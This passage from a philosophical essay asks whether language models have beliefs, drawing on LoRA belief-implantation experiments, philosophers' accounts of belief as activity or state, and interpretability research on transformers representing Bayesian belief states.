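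### Are the weights the belief?

Slocum and colleagues' experiment gives the best case for a belief that someone can point to. They implanted a fact using LoRA, a form of training that leaves the original weights alone and learns a small set of numbers to add to them. This add-on is a particular item that an engineer can copy, store on a disk or delete. Deleting it removes the implanted fact, and the model again gives 350 °F as the temperature for baking cakes.

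The add-on is the difference between a model that has the belief about cakes, if it has beliefs at all, and one that doesn't. It isn't the belief itself, because it also contains everything else that the training changed, including any side effects, and it does nothing on its own. Its numbers produce the right answers about ovens and bakeries only in combination with weights that already encode a great deal about them. Adding the same numbers to a differently trained model of the same size would almost certainly not make it believe anything about cakes.

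This also limits what we can learn from the editing experiments about the argument from resemblance. Sutradhar and Roger found similar trends in behaviour when they repeated their work on two other models, Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-2-7B. But nobody disputed that networks can behave alike, since Networks A and B both gave the right answer about dogs. To refute Ramsey and colleagues on their own terms, researchers would have to find a feature shared by the weights of independently trained networks that all store the same fact. Reading two copies of Qwen with the same lens doesn't do this, because the copies began with the same weights. If Egan is right, though, their argument fails even if nobody finds such a feature, because networks can be grouped by what their weights do, just as corkscrews are grouped by what they do, whether or not they have any parts in common.

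## Whether belief requires revision over time

Some philosophers think that being open to revision is part of believing. A person's belief about baking may last for years, but she can usually say why she holds it, and we expect her to give it up if her cakes keep burning. The add-on that makes a model give 450 °F as the baking temperature can stay on a disk for years without changing. If these philosophers are right, a system that stays the same whatever happens has no beliefs, however much information it stores.

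### Believing as something a person does

Matthew Boyle describes believing as a lasting act of assenting to a proposition, and Pamela Hieronymi describes it as an activity that people engage in for reasons and never finish. Both deny that it is just a state someone is in, and both are trying to explain why we are responsible for what we believe. If Anna believes that the shop closes at six, we can ask her why and expect her to give grounds. If the grounds turn out to be bad, we expect her to change her mind.

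Boyle argues that the idea of belief as a state can't explain this, because it would leave Anna responsible for her beliefs only as she is responsible for her bicycle, which she can inspect and repair. According to Hieronymi, Anna's beliefs are her present view of how things are, unlike a lecture saved on her hard drive or an automatic e-mail reply that acts for her after she has set it up. Her beliefs therefore change as she thinks about how things are, without her having to find and alter a record.

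A spam filter's weights are a record of past training, and the filter goes on using them to sort mail until someone replaces them. The crude picture of belief as a stored state therefore describes the filter quite accurately, though Boyle and Hieronymi know that nobody defends it as an account of human belief.

An obvious objection to calling belief an activity is that "I'm believing it" sounds wrong, though we can normally describe activities this way. Boyle answers that believing is an activity "in stasis", which need not involve any change. Holding a door shut is one such activity, since nothing has to move. But "she was holding the door shut" is ordinary English, and "she was believing that it was shut" still isn't.

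Boyle may not need the claim that belief is an activity. He also holds that believing exercises a person's capacity to respond to reasons, and that could be true even if belief is a state. A magnet exercises its power to attract iron when a nail jumps towards it, and also while the nail stays stuck to it. Anna might likewise exercise her capacity to respond to reasons both in making up her mind and in continuing to believe what she decided.

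Matthew Chrisman argues that calling belief an activity doesn't explain why we are answerable for our beliefs, because digestion is also an activity and we aren't answerable for it in the same way. Similarly, a forward pass happens over time, but this gives us no reason to hold the filter answerable for its output.

### A state the believer is in

David Hunter agrees with Boyle and Hieronymi that many theories of belief leave out the believer. He blames four assumptions about mental states: that beliefs are particular things inside a person, that they are true or false, that the person inspects and adjusts them when reasoning, and that they cause the person's actions. He rejects all four, and his reason for rejecting the first is much the same as Marcus's. He still holds that believing is a state.

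His main comparison is between believing and owning. A woman who reorganises her library moves the books without changing her ownership of them. Similarly, when Anna reconsiders whether the shop closes at six, she thinks about the shop rather than examining something in her head.

Hunter also denies that states of belief are true or false. A mass of 7 kg involves the number 7, which is odd, but the mass isn't odd. A belief likewise involves a proposition, which can be true or false, but the believer, not the belief, is right or wrong.

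Hunter explains how beliefs matter to action by comparing believing to being in a place. Marco can walk equally well in Campinas and London, but he can walk along Regent Street only in London. Moving to London gives him an opportunity, not a new ability. Similarly, believing that the shop closes at six puts Anna in a position to hurry for that reason, but the belief itself doesn't move her legs.

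On Hunter's account, believing need not be an activity, but it requires a subject who can do, think or feel things in the light of a possible fact. The spam filter has no obvious subject of this kind. A language model is less clear. After Anna mentions her nut allergy, the same weights produce different recipes, so her message changes what the system does without giving it new abilities. That resembles Marco's move to London, but it is still an open question whether the system leaves out nuts in the light of her allergy or her words merely cause it to do so.

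### Checking against the world

Murray Shanahan, a researcher in cognitive robotics, argues in *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022) that a bare language model doesn't believe anything in the full sense. By "bare" he means the network that computes probabilities for the next token, without the programs around it. If asked which country lies south of Rwanda, the model may produce "Burundi". According to Shanahan, it has only worked out which words are likely to come next in text of the kind it learned from.

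Shanahan thinks that something counts as a belief about the world we share only if its holder can revise beliefs using evidence from that world. Without this ability, he argues, a system can't distinguish truth from falsehood. Someone who believes that Burundi is south of Rwanda can look at a map and change her mind if it shows otherwise, but the bare model can't look at a map or anything else.

He also considers a larger system that regularly consults a reference work and edits the model's weights to match. He accepts that it would be more natural to say this system has beliefs, but the beliefs would belong to the whole system, since the model inside it would still only predict text. He still advises caution, because our talk of belief developed among people who share a world and a way of life.

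Many chat systems can now search the web and run programs. When a coding agent rewrites code after a failed test, it has checked something outside its own text and acted on the result. Shanahan's argument concerns only the bare model, so it leaves open whether such an agent has beliefs. Receiving the test result only as text doesn't by itself rule out belief, since everything people learn about the world reaches their brains as nerve signals. It matters more whether the text depends reliably on what happened, and whether the system can choose what to check.

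Shanahan's requirement may seem too strict for people. The man with Capgras delusion may reject all evidence that the woman he lives with is really his wife, yet many psychiatrists would still call his conviction a belief. Shanahan can reply that he requires only a general ability to revise beliefs, which the man uses whenever he learns that a shop has closed or a train is late, and which the spam filter lacks.

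### What a system with frozen weights can revise

Engineers call weights "frozen" when training has ended and they no longer change. With frozen weights, no message affects how the spam filter handles the next one. Outputs of 0.83 for one message and 0.13 for another would not be a revision of belief, because they concern different messages.

A language model with frozen weights can revise its answers within a conversation. Suppose Anna says she is allergic to nuts, then later writes that a new test has shown she isn't. The model can start suggesting walnut cake again. The activations for her first message stay the same, but the model computes new ones for the later text, and these can draw on both messages.

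This revision lasts only as long as the text. In a new conversation, the model has no trace of either message unless a program has saved one. A person with severe anterograde amnesia, who can't form lasting new memories, is in a similar position. She can follow an argument and change her mind for a few minutes, and she still believes much of what she learned before her illness. So the inability to revise anything permanently doesn't by itself show that a language model has no beliefs.

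The model can't change the general tendencies in its weights during a conversation. If it learned an error from its training data, users can correct it in many conversations, and the next one will still begin with the same error. Only further training or editing of the weights can change that.

### A belief state worked out by hand

Mathematicians have a precise account of how an ideal observer should revise probabilities as signals arrive. For example, a machine might have two hidden states. At each step it stays in its current state with probability 0.9 and otherwise switches. It then sends a signal, A or B. The signal is A with probability 0.8 in the first state and 0.2 in the second. The observer knows these probabilities but sees only the signals.

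At each step the observer first allows for a possible switch and then applies Bayes' theorem. If both states are equally likely at the start and the signals are A, A and B, the calculation goes like this:

| Signal | First state, before the signal | Signal and first state | Signal and second state | First state, after the signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.50 | 0.50 × 0.8 = 0.40 | 0.50 × 0.2 = 0.10 | 0.40 / 0.50 = 0.80 |
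| A | 0.80 × 0.9 + 0.20 × 0.1 = 0.74 | 0.74 × 0.8 = 0.592 | 0.26 × 0.2 = 0.052 | 0.592 / 0.644 = 0.92 |
| B | 0.919 × 0.9 + 0.081 × 0.1 = 0.835 | 0.835 × 0.2 = 0.167 | 0.165 × 0.8 = 0.132 | 0.167 / 0.299 = 0.56 |

The probabilities in the last column, together with those for the second state, are the observer's Bayesian belief states. They depend on the order of the signals as well as their number, because older signals count for less when the machine may have switched since. The signals B, A and A would give the first state a probability of 0.84. If the machine never switched, both orders would give 0.80. The chance of a switch also keeps the probability from rising above about 0.96, even after an endless run of A's.

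### Fractals in a transformer

We can draw a belief state as a point on a line from 0 to 1 if there are two hidden states, or as a point in a triangle if there are three. Each corner of the triangle represents certainty about one state, and the centre represents thinking all three are equally likely. Every sequence of signals leads to one point in the triangle, so we can calculate the whole pattern of points in advance if we know how the source works.

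In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) looked for such a pattern inside a transformer, the type of network behind most current language models. Their source, Mess3, is close to a three-state version of our machine. Each state persists with probability 0.9 and sends its own letter with probability 0.85. The belief states of this source form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales. The researchers trained a small four-layer transformer to predict the next letter. The training data contained only strings of letters, with no information about the hidden states.

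They then recorded 64 activations for every possible input and fitted a linear probe, a formula that maps these activations to the points in the triangle. The probe's outputs formed the fractal. To check that the probe hadn't just produced the shape they wanted, they fitted it to 20% of the data and tested it on the rest, where the pattern was still clear. When they shuffled the points so that each input had the wrong one, the probe mapped everything to the centre. The pattern also emerged gradually during training, as the network's predictions improved.

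These belief states contain more than a prediction of the next token. For example, suppose a source repeats 0, then 1, then a random 0 or 1, and an observer who has just started watching has seen two digits. If they were "01", the next digit is equally likely to be 0 or 1 because it is the random one. If they were "10", the odds are the same, but because the observer can't tell whether the pattern is about to restart or has just restarted. The digit after next is certain to be 0 in the first case, but has only a 0.25 probability of being 0 in the second.

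To test whether a transformer keeps such distinctions, the researchers used a source that sends two random digits, then a third that is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. The source has 36 belief states, many of which give the same prediction for the next digit. Distances between the network's representations closely matched distances between belief states (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match), but matched distances between next-digit predictions much less well (0.31). The representation was spread over several layers, and the last layer alone didn't contain it, presumably because the output is only a prediction of the next digit.

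A network has good reason to keep information about later digits, because it will have to predict those too and will do worse if it has thrown away something relevant to them. But Shai and colleagues note that someone has built a transformer by hand that predicts the two-digit source perfectly without representing its belief states linearly. The linear pattern is therefore a discovery about trained networks and doesn't follow from good prediction alone. The 2024 experiments also didn't test whether the network uses the pattern, or whether it calculates the pattern by Bayesian updating.

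### Updating without going step by step

Our observer computes each belief state from the last one. A transformer can't do this within a single layer, because the layer processes all positions in parallel. Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues trained one-layer transformers on Mess3 sources with various settings and worked out how they get around this limit (*Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, 2025).

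Attention, the part of a layer that brings in information from earlier positions, can add up contributions from earlier tokens, but each contribution depends only on its own token and the weight attention gives it. The researchers therefore asked what the best estimate would be if each token added a separate correction to a starting value.

In our two-state example, the starting value is 0.5, and a single A raises it by 0.3, while a single B lowers it by 0.3. Each correction shrinks by a factor of 0.8 per step, because the machine may have switched. The results differ from the correct ones:

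| Signals so far | Step-by-step updating | Adding separate corrections |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.50 + 0.30 = 0.80 |
| A, A | 0.92 | 0.50 + 0.24 + 0.30 = 1.04 |
| A, A, B | 0.56 | 0.50 + 0.19 + 0.24 − 0.30 = 0.63 |

The second sum is greater than 1, so it can't be a probability, and these values need to be corrected. In a transformer layer, the feedforward part does this. It comes after attention and works on each position separately.

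Piotrowski and colleagues found both stages. After attention, the activations formed a distorted fractal close to the one their formula predicted, although the match was worse for sources whose states sent their own letter very often or very rarely. After the feedforward part, the activations formed the correct fractal. Attention's weight on earlier tokens also shrank with distance at the rate the formula predicted.

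The theory also predicted that a network with a single attention unit, or "head", would perform poorly on a source that switches so often that being in a state now is evidence against being in it at the next step. For such a source, the corrections have to alternate between positive and negative, but attention weights can't be negative. The single-head network did perform poorly, and adding a second head solved the problem because one head could supply the positive corrections and the other the negative ones.

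These networks calculate the belief state after the third signal afresh from all three signals, rather than by revising the belief state after the second. Similarly, a juror might go back over all the evidence after each witness instead of adjusting her previous verdict, and we would still say that she had revised her view. Hieronymi could hardly object to the method either, because she denies that changing one's mind means altering a stored record. She would object instead that nobody in the network is answerable for the result.

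A deeper transformer can pass partly updated results from one layer to later positions in the next, so the one-layer account may not describe it fully. According to later work cited in the 2024 study, recurrent networks, which do carry activations from one step to the next, also represent belief states. We therefore can't tell from the geometry alone how a network arrived at it.

### Keeping track of several things at once

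People can usually revise their beliefs about one subject without reconsidering all the others. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) tested whether transformers also keep subjects separate. They combined signals from five independent sources into single tokens, one for each combination. The network received 432 different tokens, with nothing to indicate that each had five parts.

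A single belief state for the whole combination consists of 3^5 = 243 probabilities, which take 242 numbers to specify because they must add up to 1. Tracking the sources separately takes two numbers each, or 10 in total. Before training, about 100 dimensions accounted for 95% of the variation in the activations, compared with 11 after training. A network using the combined belief state would have needed 135. The directions for different sources had also become nearly perpendicular, so the network could change what it represented about one source with little effect on the others.

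The researchers then made separate tracking inaccurate by replacing some tokens with random ones. Suppose a token is evidence that source 1 is in state X and source 2 is in state Y, but later tokens show that source 1 was not in state X. The first token was probably random, so an ideal observer would also discount it as evidence about source 2. A network that tracks the sources separately can't do this. Yet at every noise level, the networks' representations shrank to roughly 10 dimensions within hundreds of training steps. With little noise, they stayed near that number. With more noise, they gradually expanded, which improved the networks' predictions.

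This early tendency toward separate tracking makes the networks less like Harman's reasoner, who adjusts a whole view in response to a single observation. But it gives them states that can change one at a time, which Ramsey, Stich and Garon thought networks like their own would lack. These are temporary states in the activations, so the result doesn't show that the weights store separate beliefs.

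In *Beliefs in feedback*, Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026) tested whether a network uses such states by changing them. Their sequences came from two simple programs, called agents, each responding to the other's last signal. A linear formula recovered the belief states about both agents almost perfectly, with an R² of at least 0.992. The researchers then replaced the network's representation of one agent with one from a different sequence. If the network used that representation, its predictions should change to those that Bayes' theorem gives for the inserted belief state. They moved about 98% of the way there from the original predictions. Inserting a mixture of the old and new representations gave intermediate predictions.

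That answers, for these networks, the question about use that the 2024 study left open, though the method didn't work for every source tested. Ehrlich and colleagues also showed that whether a network tracks the agents separately depends on which signals it receives. When they hid one agent's signals, the number of dimensions needed to explain 95% of the variation rose from 16 to 27 on average, because uncertainty about one agent had become linked to uncertainty about the other.

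### Working out which source is speaking

An observer may not know which source is sending the signals. Simplex, the research organisation where several of these researchers work, uses this idea to explain how a language model with frozen weights can seem to learn a new task from a few examples in its prompt. The model was trained on data from many sources, such as encyclopaedias, forums and computer code. On this account, the examples help it infer which kind of source the prompt comes from.

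Simplex tested the idea with 29 coins whose chances of heads ran in equal steps from 1/30 to 29/30. Networks were trained on sequences of tosses, each from a single coin chosen at random. When a network is then given a sequence from the fair coin, its first prediction should be 0.5, which is exactly right. If the first toss is heads, coins that favour heads become more likely, so Bayes' theorem raises the prediction for heads to 0.66. The average log loss on the fair coin then rises from 0.69 to 0.74. An ideal observer therefore gets worse before getting better, and the trained networks did too. Networks trained on more coins took longer to settle on the fair one.

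This kind of revision works only among possibilities that the training covered. Suppose a network has learned to track our two-state machine perfectly, and someone then lowers the probability of staying in the same state from 0.9 to 0.5. Earlier signals then carry no information about the current state, so after A, A and B the correct probability for the first state is 0.20, but the network will still give 0.56. It can revise its estimate of the machine's current state, but not its assumptions about how the machine works, unless its training included machines that work differently.

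### Do large language models follow Bayes' theorem?

Nobody can calculate the correct belief states for ordinary text, so researchers test large language models with simpler problems or check whether their answers are consistent. Coin-toss tests are the closest to the Simplex experiment. In *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (2025), Ritwik Gupta and colleagues gave several language models sequences of tosses and compared their predictions with those of Bayes' theorem. The models often wrongly favored one side at first, and telling them how the coin was biased helped less than showing them tosses. But given enough tosses, their predictions changed roughly as the theorem requires, so their errors came mainly from their starting assumptions.

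Another test needs no correct answer for comparison. An observer who knows how likely each possible new observation is, and how she would respond to it, can't expect the next observation to move her prediction in a particular direction. Suppose she has seen two heads and one tail from a coin whose bias was equally likely to be any value at first. She should give the next toss a 0.60 chance of heads. Her prediction should rise to 0.67 after another head and fall to 0.50 after a tail. The average of these two predictions, weighted by the chance of each outcome, is 0.60 × 0.67 + 0.40 × 0.50, which is again 0.60.

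Fabian Falck, Ziyu Wang and Chris Holmes applied this test in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (2024). They let models continue sequences with their own predictions and found that the average drifted in ways it shouldn't for a Bayesian observer. The models' uncertainty also failed to shrink at the expected rate as the data grew. Falck and colleagues concluded that learning from examples in a prompt isn't Bayesian. This doesn't contradict Gupta and colleagues, because a model's predictions can move in roughly the right direction and still fail a stricter test of whether they are consistent with one another.

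Models have also done badly when they had to infer something less obvious than a coin's bias. In a 2025 study of "Bayesian teaching", Linlu Qiu and colleagues had language models recommend flights to a simulated user over several rounds. After each round the models were told which flight the user preferred. A Bayesian assistant could use this information to gradually work out how much the user cared about price or the number of stops. The language models improved much less with further rounds than the Bayesian assistant. When the researchers trained the models to imitate the assistant's predictions, including its early mistakes, the models got better at this task and at others they hadn't been trained on.

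All these tests used models that developers have since replaced, so current models may make larger or smaller errors. Failing the tests also doesn't show that a system has no beliefs. People neglect base rates and cling to first impressions, and we still say they have beliefs but revise them badly.

### Tracking a source and holding something true

Passing the tests doesn't show that a system has beliefs either. Many navigation devices estimate their position with a Kalman filter, a formula that combines the last estimate with new measurements. Under certain assumptions about the errors, the filter computes the exact Bayesian posterior. The device revises its estimate many times a minute, yet few people would say that it believes it is in Leipzig. A system can have a "belief state", the technical term for a probability distribution, whether or not it believes anything.

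The experiments on transformers also used sources much simpler than ordinary language. Those in the 2024 study had three to five hidden states and two or three tokens, whereas modern language models can have vocabularies of more than 50,000 tokens. For realistic text, a complete belief state would need more dimensions than a network has, so Shai and colleagues expect that a network would have to compress any such representation, though nobody yet knows what information it would keep.

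Even in the small experiments, it isn't obvious what the belief states are about. Infinitely many machines with different hidden states could send signals with the same statistics, and the theory selects the smallest. Ehrlich and colleagues prove that any sequence of paired signals could have come from two agents responding to each other, whether or not there were two. They leave open which of several possible divisions a transformer tends to use. So when a researcher says that an activation represents a belief about agent 1, the reference to agent 1 comes partly from how the researcher chose to describe the system. Dennett's point that a thermostat's switch could equally well control a water tank also applies here.

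Having the right probability also differs from being right about the state. After the signals A and A, our observer gives the first state a probability of 0.92. If the machine is actually in the second state, she hasn't made a mistake, because 0.92 is correct for her evidence, but someone who had concluded outright that it was in the first state would be wrong. The transformer's activations can summarize the signals inaccurately, but they don't single out either state as the actual one.

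On the view that belief comes in degrees, no outright conclusion is necessary, and 0.92 could be a credence if it also guided what the network does. In these experiments, though, the network uses its representation only to predict signals. Ehrlich and colleagues' insertions therefore show that the representation has an effect, but a much narrower one than Claude's representation of the passage's language, where a single swap changed the author, the greeting and the currency.
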